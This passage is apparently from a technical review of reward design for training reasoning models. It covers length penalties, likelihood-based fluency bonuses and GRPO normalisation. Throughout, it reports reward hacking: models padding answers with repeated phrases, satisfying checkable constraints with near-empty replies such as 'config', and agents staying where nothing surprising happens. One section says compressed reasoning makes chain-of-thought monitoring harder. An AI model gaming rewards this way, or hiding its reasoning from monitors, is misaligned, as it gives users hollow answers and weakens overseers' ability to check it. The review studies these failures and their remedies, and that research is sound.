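The most common answer from the policy with longer reasoning is right on two more questions, but its responses are less consistent. Nohara and colleagues measured inconsistency as the share of responses that differ from the most common answer, and found that it grew with length among the longer-reasoning policies. It was often high at very short lengths too, because those models had not converged on any answer. Each point on their curves is a separately trained policy, so the policies differ in more than length.

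The best length therefore depends on how a developer will use the model. A moderate length suits a product that generates one response per question, while a system that takes a vote among many responses can benefit from longer reasoning.

The timing results in *DLER* also show the shortened model falling behind the original when each gets several attempts at a problem. On AIME 2024, the two 7-billion-parameter models were almost equal with one response each. With 16 responses, the original found at least one correct answer on 83.3% of problems and the shortened model on 75.2%, a gap of only two or three problems because AIME 2024 has 30. The shortened model needed 256 responses to reach 83.3%, but it was still faster, taking 85 seconds per problem to generate them compared with 221 seconds for the original's 16.

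### Which questions lose accuracy

Average accuracy can hide most of the damage, because easy questions lose little when a model writes less. This table compares penalties on Qwen3-4B in the experiments by Wang and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Correctness reward only | With soft limit | With relative bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.1% | 94.5% | 93.3% |
| MATH500 | 93.6% | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 61.9% | 54.8% | 43.8% |
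| AIME 2025 | 50.5% | 44.5% | 37.3% |
| HMMT 2025 | 31.7% | 26.1% | 20.5% |

The relative bonus shortened responses by about half on both GSM8K and AIME 2024. Accuracy fell by less than 3 points on GSM8K but by 18 points on AIME 2024.

A benchmark's difficulty is only a rough guide to how hard its problems are for a particular model. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, instead sorted questions by how often each model solved them in 64 attempts. Response length made little difference to accuracy on questions the model solved more than 75% of the time, or at most 25% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest when a response was about as long as the model's average correct response or slightly shorter, and lower when it was much shorter or much longer.

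Part of this pattern follows from the grouping, because accuracy can't vary much among questions chosen for being nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The middle group was also small, containing only 39 of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K and 20 of the 500 in MATH500 for Qwen3-4B. The model answered three quarters of the GSM8K questions correctly on all 64 attempts. A developer who tests a length penalty only on GSM8K is therefore mostly using questions that the model would get right anyway.

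The same researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with a fixed penalty per token, about 30 times smaller than the one that reduced Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy by a third. Responses became shorter at every level of difficulty. Accuracy dropped slightly on the easiest questions and improved on many that the model had previously solved 25 to 50% of the time. He, Zhou and colleagues suggest that long responses to such questions often add steps that override a correct line of reasoning. They compared the trained model with the original, so some of the gain may have come from training on correct answers rather than from the length penalty.

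On Qwen3-4B, the same penalty at first shortened responses without reducing accuracy, but average length later rose because wrong responses were getting longer. The researchers suspect that continued pressure to shorten responses damaged the model's ability to finish a solution, which left more responses incoherent.

*PACE* (2026) argues that a single per-token penalty is hard to set for a mix of questions. If a correct answer earns 1 and an empty response earns 0, the penalty must be below 0.0001 per token for a correct 10,000-token solution to earn a positive reward. Even at that limit, padding a 500-token answer to 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by only 0.05, which is a weak incentive to be brief. If attempts succeed only 10% of the time and failures receive the same per-token penalty, the limit drops to 0.00001.

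Allowing more tokens for hard questions has had mixed results. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) reports that shortening answers to easy problems did not reduce accuracy and that lengthening answers to hard ones improved it. Nohara and colleagues likewise found that on AIME 2025, the hardest of their mathematics benchmarks, accuracy kept rising with length for two of their three models. But when He, Zhou and colleagues tested DAST, an earlier method that adjusts length to difficulty, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 44.1% while its responses grew slightly longer. In a separate run that rewarded length on every question, later growth in response length came with more repetition.

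The CARE method makes no assumption about difficulty. It sorts the 16 rollouts for a question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. It penalises length if the shorter half did better, rewards it if the longer half did better, and ignores it if they tie. On Qwen3-4B, this gave 57.4% accuracy with an average of 6,907 tokens, compared with 54.8% and 7,767 tokens for a correctness reward alone. This comparison is noisy, though. When the full group favoured shorter or longer rollouts, a random 8 of the 16 gave the same result only 74% of the time.

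### Whether the findings conflict

Wang and colleagues included the same 7-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA used in their experiments, which helps explain the disagreement. The table gives average accuracy on their seven benchmarks, with average tokens in brackets.

| Model | Original | Correctness reward only | With soft limit | With relative bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.4% (8,809) | 69.5% (5,689) | 66.3% (4,712) | 60.3% (2,993) |
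| Qwen3-8B | 68.9% (9,250) | 70.6% (5,998) | 67.6% (4,311) | 64.4% (3,967) |
| DeepSeek's 7B model | 55.6% (7,624) | 60.6% (7,384) | 61.6% (5,585) | 60.6% (5,792) |

On DeepSeek's model, the penalties shortened responses by about a quarter without lowering average accuracy, even with ordinary GRPO. This contradicts the claim by Wang and colleagues that a length penalty inevitably lowers performance. It also weakens NVIDIA's case for fixing the optimiser, since moderate length penalties seem to work without that fix. However, NVIDIA shortened responses much more, and its own GRPO run lost accuracy.

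NVIDIA compares its shortened models mainly with the originals, while Wang and colleagues also compare theirs with models trained on correctness alone. Correctness training raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's model by 5 points, so a length penalty could cancel much of that gain and the shortened model would still score no lower than the original. The Qwen3 models gained only 1 to 2 points, so a comparison with the originals would hide less of a loss. The main results in *DLER* don't include a model trained with the same recipe but without a length limit.

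NVIDIA saw a similar problem when it applied its recipe to a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano. Average length fell from 5,996 to 2,735 tokens, and accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME 2024, although it improved slightly on three of the other four benchmarks. The researchers blame public training data that was too easy for the model. They recovered the lost AIME accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the parameter changes from training, scaled down by 30%, to the original model. The merged model averaged 3,237 tokens.

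The optimiser also matters. Wang and colleagues used the group-wise normalisation and symmetric 20% clipping that NVIDIA considers harmful, so their results don't show how a penalty would perform under NVIDIA's recipe. In a preliminary test by Nohara and colleagues that varied only the batch settings, a model's responses shrank and its accuracy declined when the algorithm made many updates from each batch of rollouts, but neither happened when it made one. Their main experiments used dynamic sampling and most of *DAPO*'s other settings, but strong length penalties still reduced accuracy.

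The findings mostly describe different conditions. A moderate limit removes padding and failed attempts with little loss of accuracy, even with a standard optimiser. The 8,192-token cap in the correctness-only runs probably helped to shorten Qwen3-4B's responses by 35%, and accuracy rose by a point. Moonshot AI's reduction of 25 to 30% on a trillion-parameter model was similarly moderate. The effect of deeper cuts depends more on the optimiser and on how much the model can still gain from training, and accuracy falls first on competition problems. Neither group trained Qwen3-4B under one tight limit with both optimisers, which would be the most informative test. All the models in this dispute have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so deeper cuts may become harmful at a different point for larger models.

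A developer can compare a model trained to reason more briefly with a baseline trained with the same optimiser but no length term. The most informative problems for this comparison are those the model solves only some of the time. If the model with shorter reasoning is less accurate on these problems, loosening the length limit or reducing the length term's weight is a better first remedy than a more elaborate penalty.

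### Shorter reasoning and human oversight

Shorter reasoning can also make a model harder to oversee, which accuracy scores don't measure. Developers often have a second model read the written reasoning for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found across 13 evaluations that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and it listed limits on reasoning length as a possible threat to monitoring. This evidence is indirect, because OpenAI varied how long models reasoned but did not test a length penalty. Bakker and Anwar's *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) is a closer test. Compressed reasoning was one of three conditions that had made its test models harder to monitor. Extra training that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's output improved monitoring in all three. Longer reasoning may also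 become less revealing as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. Developers who rely on reading the reasoning should therefore test how well a monitor works before and after adding a length penalty.

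## Adding a fluency reward scored by a frozen model

A response can be correct, short and in the right format but still hard to read, so some developers also reward fluency. The usual method is to reward text whose tokens have high probability under a frozen model. This takes little extra compute, because training with a KL penalty already requires a reference model, and that model can score a finished response in one pass. But very predictable text is often repetitive or empty, and in the most direct experiment so far, a plain bonus for predictability led to worse responses than no fluency bonus.

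### From token probabilities to a score

For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $L$ tokens, the score is the average log-probability per token under the reference model:

$$\ell(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. A token with probability 0.5 contributes −0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 contributes −4.6. Scores closer to zero therefore mean more predictable text.

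Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $\exp(-\ell)$. An average of −1.5 is a perplexity of about 4.5, equivalent to choosing among 4.5 equally likely tokens at each step. Raising the average log-probability is the same as lowering the perplexity.

### How padding raises the average

Suppose a model writes a reasonable 100-token answer with an average of −1.5, then repeats a stock phrase for another 400 tokens. After a phrase has appeared a few times, a language model gives its next repetition a high probability, so suppose the repeated tokens average −0.2. The new score is

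$$\frac{100 \times (-1.5) + 400 \times (-0.2)}{500} = \frac{-230}{500} = -0.46$$

The padding lowers the answer's perplexity from 4.5 to 1.6 without improving the answer. If accuracy and the fluency score both have a weight of 1, the original answer gets a reward of $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ when it is correct. A wrong answer with the padding gets slightly more, −0.46.

Any addition raises the average log-probability if it is more predictable than the text before it, so padding could also be a restatement of the question or a polite closing paragraph. Leaving out surprising text also raises the average. If 90 of the original tokens average −1 and the other 10 average −6, those 10 account for 40% of the total, and removing them would raise the average from −1.5 to −1 if the other probabilities stayed the same. The removed tokens may well be the names, numbers and technical terms that make the answer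 useful.

Using the sum instead of the average removes the reward for padding. Padding lowers the summed score from −150 to −230, because every token has a probability below 1 and so reduces the total. But the sum also acts as a length penalty, and it penalises surprising tokens more than predictable ones. At a weight of 0.0033, text that averages −1.5 per token incurs a penalty of 0.005 per token, the same penalty that led Llama-3.2-1B to lose a third of its accuracy on GSM8K. An empty response has the best possible sum. A designer therefore has to choose between a score that favours padding and one that favours stopping early, unless something else in the reward prevents both.

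### Fluency rewards before reasoning models

Researchers were using language models to reward fluency well before they trained reasoning models this way. A fluency reward was an obvious fix because reinforcement learning often damaged the text it was meant to improve. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) lists reports of less fluent or less varied output in translation, summarisation, dialogue, story writing and code generation.

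Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, tested a fluency reward on a system that writes questions about Wikipedia articles. The reward was the negative perplexity of the question under a separate language model. Training raised this reward by 1.48 points, but human ratings of fluency rose only from 3.98 to 4.07 out of 5, and the share of questions that people judged answerable fell from 67% to 61%. A reward for relevance to the article, with no fluency term, raised the human fluency rating to 4.24.

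The reward matched human judgement poorly, partly because it depended on how common the words were. "Dan Smith was born in what year? Dan Smith" received a high reward despite the repeated name. The same text with "Kenji Mizoguchi" in place of "Dan Smith" received a low reward, because the language model gave rare names low probabilities whether or not the sentence was well written.

Xie, Pan and colleagues recommend checking how well a reward agrees with human ratings before training on it. This check takes little effort and can rule out a bad fluency score, but a good result doesn't show that the score is safe to train on. Perplexity may separate clear sentences from garbled ones in a sample of ordinary responses and still rate repetitive text best, and the sample would be unlikely to reveal this because the model almost never writes such text before training.

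### How a KL penalty differs

A KL penalty also uses the reference model's log-probabilities, so a fluency reward can look like a second version of the same thing. The difference is visible when the penalty is written out. For a policy $\pi$,

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Subtracting this penalty with a coefficient $\beta$ gives

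$$-\beta\,\text{KL} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\,H(\pi)$$

The first term is a summed fluency reward. The second is the policy's entropy, $H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. A fluency bonus alone lacks the entropy term, so its optimal policy is different.

With a task reward $r(y)$ and a KL penalty, as Korbak and colleagues explain, the best policy is

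$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is the reference distribution with good responses made more likely and bad ones less likely. Without the entropy term, the best policy always produces whichever response has the highest value of $r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives two correct ones probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong one 0.5. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $\beta = 0.5$, the two ideal policies are:

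| Response | Reference model | Best policy with KL penalty | Best policy with summed fluency bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, more common wording | 30% | 53% | 100% |
| Correct, less common wording | 20% | 35% | 0% |
| Wrong | 50% | 12% | 0% |

The KL penalty keeps the two correct responses in their original ratio of 3 to 2. The bonus removes the less common one. It also removes the wrong answer here, but a larger $\beta$ would make that answer the optimum, because it is the most probable text. With the averaged score, the optimum is again a single response, but it may be long and repetitive.

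Padding can shrink a KL penalty but can't turn it into a reward. If the policy becomes almost certain of its repeated tokens, while the reference model gives them an average log-probability of −0.2, each one adds about 0.2 to the total penalty. If the two models agree exactly, the padding adds nothing. But GRPO in its usual form averages the penalty over the tokens of a response, as the formulas in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) show. A response that drifts by 0.5 per token for 100 tokens has an average penalty of 0.5, and adding 400 tokens on which the models agree reduces that average to 0.1.

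Real training stops long before it reaches these ideal policies, but it is still pushed towards the reference distribution in one case and towards that distribution's most predictable text in the other.

### Constraints met by responses that say nothing

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, provide the most detailed test of a fluency reward. In their task, a user makes a request and adds constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The main reward was the share of constraints that a response met. The program did not check whether the response answered the request, so this reward left more unchecked than the accuracy reward in mathematics.

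Even frontier models sometimes meet a constraint with a poor answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation, which three judge models rated 9.33 out of 10. With an added requirement for exactly five numbers, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00. Among the frontier models that Yoon and colleagues compared, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers.

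They then trained five model settings with GRPO: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a thinking mode, and an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 family. The training set contained 95,373 prompts, each with one to five constraints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well the final responses answered the requests, from 1 to 10.

Training with the constraint reward alone raised average constraint satisfaction on the IFBench benchmark from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, but response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. One trained model, asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, answered "config". Another was asked about relativistic speed and told to put an emoji after every sentence. It wrote one sentence on the subject and a second stating that every sentence ended with an emoji.

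Quality also fell by an average of 1.26 points on prompts where the original model had already met the constraints, compared with 2.05 points where training had turned a failure into a pass. The models had begun to use shortcuts even where they weren't needed, as well as for constraints they couldn't otherwise satisfy.

### A direct likelihood bonus

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to argue that the constraint reward leaves something out. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and a response $y$,

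$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The first term covers whether the response meets the constraints, which the program checks. The second is the probability of the response given only the request. The last doesn't depend on the response. The answer "config" is a very unlikely reply to a request to explain some code, so a reward that included the second term would discourage it.

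The argument explains why the likelihood is useful, but it doesn't justify the score Yoon and colleagues use. Bayes' rule contains the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over tokens. They replace the sum with an average, probably because the sum would favour short responses, but averaging lets the model being trained raise its score by padding its responses.

They tested the direct approach on Qwen3-1.7B without thinking. If $r$ is the share of constraints met, the reward was

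$$R = r + 0.1\,\exp(\ell)\,\mathbb{1}[r > 0]$$

The exponential turns the average log-probability into a number between 0 and 1. A response that met no constraint already received no bonus.

The average log-probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 that the same model reached without the likelihood bonus. Average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, close to the 2,048-token maximum. The share of two-token sequences in a response that were distinct fell from 71.3% before training to 17.7%. This likelihood inflation closely resembles the invented padding example.

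The bonus was also small. An average of −1.50 gave a bonus of about 0.022 and an average of −0.68 gave about 0.051, while meeting every constraint earned a reward of 1. The difference can still steer training because GRPO compares rollouts within a group and rescales their rewards.

### Keeping the likelihood within bounds

The method that Yoon and colleagues propose instead, CALIF, pays a fixed bonus when the likelihood falls within a range and nothing extra for going higher. Before training, the reference model writes two responses for each prompt, one to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. The reference model then scores both as replies to the request alone. The first score, $\ell_0$, is the lower bound and the second, $\ell_1$, is the upper bound. The reward is

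$$R = \begin{cases} r & \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[r > 0] & \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$ in the main experiments. Suppose the bounds for a prompt are −1.6 and −1.1, and three rollouts all meet every constraint. A one-word reply that averages −5 earns 1, a full answer that averages −1.4 earns 1.1, and a padded answer that averages −0.46 earns 0. If the two sampled responses happen to score in the opposite order, no range exists, so the method pays no bonus and only cancels the reward above $\ell_1$.

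Across the five settings, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 and quality slightly, from 4.51 to 4.59. When GPT-5.6 Sol compared CALIF's responses with those from models trained only on constraints, CALIF won 78% of the time, counting ties as half. CALIF also beat the original models on 40 of 45 measurements from three other instruction-following benchmarks, while training only on constraints beat them on 14.

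Tests on Qwen3-1.7B show what each bound contributes:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average log-probability | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
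| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Without the lower bound, the results were almost the same as with no bonus. Nearly every response that meets a constraint then receives the same extra 0.1, and GRPO subtracts any amount that all the rollouts in a group share. Without the upper bound, responses became longer and more predictable, and quality fell by about half a point. This was much less damage than the direct bonus caused. A fixed bonus for passing a threshold seems to remove much of the incentive for inflation, since repeating a phrase for another thousand tokens adds no reward.

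The exact position of the bounds mattered less. Yoon and colleagues sampled eight responses of each kind instead of one and used the uncertainty in the averages to set a narrower and a wider range. Quality was 4.04 with the narrower range and 4.00 with the wider one, and constraint satisfaction was 28.67 and 30.67, respectively.

### Whether a stronger KL penalty would do

Raising the KL coefficient is a simpler way to try to prevent the empty responses. Yoon and colleagues tested seven values with the constraint-only reward. At 0.05, 50 times the default, quality returned to 3.98, its level before training. But constraint satisfaction was only 23.00, less than a point above where it started, compared with 28.78 for CALIF.

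This fits the formula for the KL optimum. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model's responses to the full prompt, and those responses usually break the prompt's constraints. CALIF instead scores a response as a reply to the request without the constraints, so the policy can move away from those responses as long as the result still reads like a plausible answer. CALIF's gains held for every bonus size from 0.001 to 1, and it largely preserved quality even without a KL penalty.

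Another alternative is to have a second language model grade the responses and to give the same bonus for an above-average grade. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge led to higher quality scores than CALIF, at 5.43 against 5.23 on the Tülu model and 5.32 against 4.95 on Qwen3-4B with thinking. The judge-based runs had an advantage on quality because the judge used the same grading instructions as the final evaluation. Their constraint satisfaction was two to three points lower than CALIF's. When the Tülu model graded its own responses, its quality score was only 4.64. CALIF needs no judge during training and adds at most one pass of the reference model per rollout.

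### What the bounded reward gives up

CALIF improved constraint satisfaction only 43% as much as the constraint-only reward did. Part of that gap is not a real loss, because replies such as "config" count as successes in the constraint-only figure. But the gap may still be too large for a developer who needs every constraint met, for instance because another program reads the output.

The bounds also depend on the reference model's abilities. CALIF assumes that this model already answers the request well, and it gives no credit to responses more predictable than one sampled answer. A clear, plainly worded reply could by chance be more predictable than that sample and lose its whole reward.

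Padding can still earn the bonus if the average stays below the upper bound. For example, adding 54 repeated tokens at −0.2 each to a useless 20-token reply that averages −5 would raise its average to about −1.5, inside the example range of −1.6 to −1.1. The trained Qwen3-1.7B model apparently did not learn to do this, since 69.8% of its two-token sequences were distinct, almost as many as before training. Padding might still emerge in a longer run or with a more capable model.

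In thinking mode, CALIF's reference model scored only the final answer, not the reasoning. The experiments therefore do not show whether a bounded likelihood reward makes long reasoning easier to follow or discourages unusual but productive steps. They also did not include mathematics training, where requiring a correct answer already rules out many of the empty responses that CALIF was designed to prevent.

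### Freezing or updating the scoring model

A frozen scoring model gives the policy a fixed target, so the policy can learn to exploit its weaknesses over the whole training run. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) compared a frozen scorer with one that changed along with the policy. The only reward was self-certainty, with no check of the answer. Self-certainty measures how far a model's predictions for the next token are from treating every token as equally likely. It is high when the model is confident about the next token, so it is related to the fluency score, but it doesn't depend in the same way on the token the policy chose.

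With the frozen scorer, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised average confidence, much as repeated phrases raise average log-probability. Responses suddenly became longer, and accuracy collapsed.

Using the current policy as the scorer prevented this. On Qwen2.5-3B, the method reached 79.2% on GSM8K and 61.2% on MATH500, compared with 82.6% and 63.6% for GRPO with correct answers. The result probably doesn't extend to every reward based on a model's confidence, because training collapsed when Zhao and colleagues rewarded low entropy instead.

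Updating the scorer could be particularly risky for a plain fluency reward. If the policy starts to repeat itself, an updated scorer will assign that repetition a higher probability, which raises the reward for it. A frozen reference model at least keeps the score tied to the language the policy produced before training. Limiting the size of the fluency reward looks safer than updating the scorer.

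### Scoring a known good answer instead

Some rewards use the same log-probabilities in a different way. They score a reference answer from the training data, after the policy's reasoning, instead of scoring the text that the policy wrote. If $z$ is the reasoning and $a^*$ is the reference answer, the reward is

$$R = \log \pi(a^* \mid x, z)$$

Good reasoning should make the right answer more probable. *GeneralThinker* (2026) measures this by taking everything before the final answer box, putting the true answer in the box and computing its probability under the current policy. Suppose two rollouts both end in the wrong answer, but the true answer has a probability of 0.2 after the first rollout's reasoning and 0.01 after the second's. Both get an accuracy reward of 0, but their log-probability rewards are −1.6 and −4.6, so training can still favour the first.

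The reference answer is fixed, so the policy can't pad the text being scored. The choice between a sum and an average also matters much less, because every rollout for a prompt has the same reference answer. Averaging divides all their rewards by the same number, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. The choice matters only in algorithms that skip this division, where a sum gives more weight to prompts with long answers.

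The choice between probability and log-probability matters for long answers. If a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.5 per token, its total probability is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Better reasoning that raised each token to 0.55 would increase the total about 14,000 times but leave it practically zero. The log-probability would rise from −69.3 to −59.8, a difference large enough to use in training. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared these reward designs on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. All of them worked on mathematics problems with short answers, but the plain probability reward produced no learning on long answers.

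A policy can still raise this reward without reasoning. In every setting that Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried, the log-probability reward at first shortened the reasoning. Its length recovered on mathematics with checkable answers but stayed very short on long-form tasks, where the models did about as well as ones fine-tuned to write the answer directly. Length rewards and KL penalties preserved the reasoning, but results got worse. The reasoning may have shortened because the policy was also the scoring model, so its updates both reinforced helpful reasoning and trained the model directly on the reference answer. That direct training can succeed without any reasoning.

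### Runaway and vanishing reasoning in NOVER

*NOVER* (2025) applies a reward of this kind to tasks without an automatic checker, including open-ended questions, translation and story writing. It measures the perplexity of a reference answer $g$ after the policy's reasoning $z$, with an adjustment for the length of the reasoning:

$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|g|\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{|g|} \log \pi_p(g_i \mid x, z, g_{<i})\right), \qquad N = 1 + \log |z|$$

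Here $|g|$ and $|z|$ are token counts and $\pi_p$ is the scoring model. The method ranks the rollouts for a prompt by this perplexity and gives higher rewards for lower perplexity. Depending on the task, it rewards either every rollout according to its rank or only the best one.

With only this reward and a format reward, training failed in two opposite ways. In some runs the reasoning grew into long, garbled text that broke the format. In others it shrank, sometimes to just a keyword naming the subject of the question. *NOVER* attributes both failures to a scoring model that no longer matched the policy.

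The length adjustment may have contributed to the explosions. If the reference answer's log-probability averages −1.5 per token, the formula gives a perplexity of 1.31 after 100 tokens of reasoning and 1.21 after 1,000. The longer rollout ranks higher even though the additional 900 tokens didn't make the answer more likely.

The developers' main remedy was to update the scoring model gradually. Every 100 steps, they replaced it with a mixture of 90% of its old parameters and 10% of the policy's, so the original parameters still had a weight of about 35% after 1,000 steps. This made both failures much rarer, although the reasoning still occasionally grew far too long. The second remedy combined an efficiency reward, for rollouts with both lower perplexity and fewer reasoning tokens than others in their group, with a rule that rollouts with a broken format received no reward at all. Without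 the gradual updates, this remedy let the model recover from failures, but they kept returning. With both remedies, training stayed stable for more than 200,000 steps.

Updating the scorer is less risky here than for a fluency reward, because the score depends on a reference answer that comes from outside the policy. A policy that falls into repetition assigns higher probability to its own repetitive text, but not necessarily to a correct reference answer. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

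On seven datasets, *NOVER* raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 31.1% to 47.3%, compared with 38.9% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The long-form results of Kwiatkowski and colleagues look less favourable, but the measures differ. *NOVER* reports accuracy, with a judge model for open-ended answers, while Kwiatkowski and colleagues also measured the likelihood of the reference answer, which fine-tuning directly maximises. Fine-tuning beat *NOVER* 29.7% to 23.4% on a test with unanswerable questions, because the original model rarely declined to answer and reinforcement learning therefore had few refusals to reward.

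*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to creative writing, with two rewards based on the likelihood of a reference response. One ranks the rollouts for a prompt. The other counts the reasoning steps that contain a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and make the reference response more likely. It ignores the size of each increase, to stop the policy from exploiting large jumps. It applies $\tanh(n/\tau)$ to the count $n$, so that each further step adds less. If $\tau$ were 3, three such steps would give a reward of 0.76 and six would give 0.96.

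The count has the same flaw as the reward that led an agent to ride a simulated bicycle in circles. A policy could write something that made the reference response less likely, then correct it and collect a reward for the correction. The cap limits this reward but doesn't remove the incentive. Using the difference in log-probability between the start and end of the reasoning would avoid the problem, but it would bring back the large jumps that Jiang and colleagues wanted to ignore.

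### Rewarding a single language

DeepSeek used a simpler readability reward in *DeepSeek-R1*: the share of words in the target language, which needs no probabilities. It added this language-consistency reward directly to the rest of the reward for both reasoning and general prompts. DeepSeek also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency remained stable with the reward, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training continued. With the reward, performance was about the same on the mathematics benchmark and slightly lower on the coding benchmark.

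This reward is also an average, so padding can raise it. If 80 of 100 words are in English, adding 100 more English words raises the score from 0.8 to 0.9. But the score can't exceed 1, and a model that keeps to one language reaches 1 without padding. Once every rollout scores 1, the term no longer affects training. A likelihood score has no such stopping point, because text can almost always be made more predictable.

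This simple reward covers only one of the things that make text readable. Reasoning written entirely in English can still be repetitive, disorganised or meaningless. For a specific complaint such as language mixing, counting words is a better first choice than a likelihood bonus. For vaguer complaints about quality, the evidence favours a bounded likelihood reward over an unbounded one, or a strong judge model if the developer can afford to run it.

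## How weights and normalisation decide which term wins

The likelihood bonus that ruined Qwen3-1.7B's responses was tiny compared with the main reward. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a term's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies among the rollouts for one prompt.

### Nominal and effective weights

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a brevity bonus adds 0.05 to short responses and 0.02 to longer ones. On an easy question, all four rollouts are correct, with totals of 1.02, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.05. The mean is 1.035 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so GRPO gives advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. Two wrong answers and two correct ones, with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, would get the same advantages, so GRPO rewards a 0.03-point gain in brevity as strongly as it would a correct answer.

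The weight in the reward formula is only a nominal weight. The effective weight of term $k$ in one group is a better guide to what the policy will learn:

$$e_k = \frac{w_k s_k}{\sigma}$$

Here $w_k$ is the nominal weight, $s_k$ is the standard deviation of the term's score within the group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total reward. In the easy group, the effective weight is 0 for accuracy and 1 for the bonus. In a second group, two of the four answers are wrong and the bonus is unrelated to correctness, so the totals are 0.02, 0.05, 1.02 and 1.05. With the same reward formula, the effective weight is now almost 1 for accuracy and 0.03 for the bonus.

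DeepSeek-V3.2 subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the easy group stay at ±0.015. DLER divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which also keeps them small if other groups in the batch vary more. Neither change affects the balance between terms inside a group, because $\sigma$ cancels in the ratio of two effective weights. If one term's weighted score varies ten times as much as another's, that term dominates with or without the division.

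### A coefficient that cancels

The same thing happens when every rollout fails. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3-based agents to complete tasks and predict what they would observe next. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household chores, success earned 10 points. The prediction reward, with a coefficient of $\lambda = 0.1$, could add at most 0.1 over a whole attempt.

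Let $s_i$ be rollout $i$'s total prediction score. If every rollout in a group fails and nothing else varies, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar{s}}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

so $\lambda$ disappears. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs ended with success rates of 0 or 1%. The agents had learned to stay in situations where nothing surprising happened, which made their predictions almost perfect. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to about the level of agents trained without the prediction reward.

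These agents are a severe case because the software pooled every step of every rollout into groups of up to 200 scores. That allows advantages as large as 14, whereas the largest possible advantage among four whole responses is about 1.7. But the same algebra applies to any reasoning model that gets a length or fluency reward on problems it can't solve. Lowering the weight $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.01 may change nothing on those problems, although $\lambda$ still matters when several small terms compete.

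### The term with the larger spread

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved a general version of the point about spread. For a large group, with the weights already included in the rewards, the correlation between reward term $k$ and the advantage is

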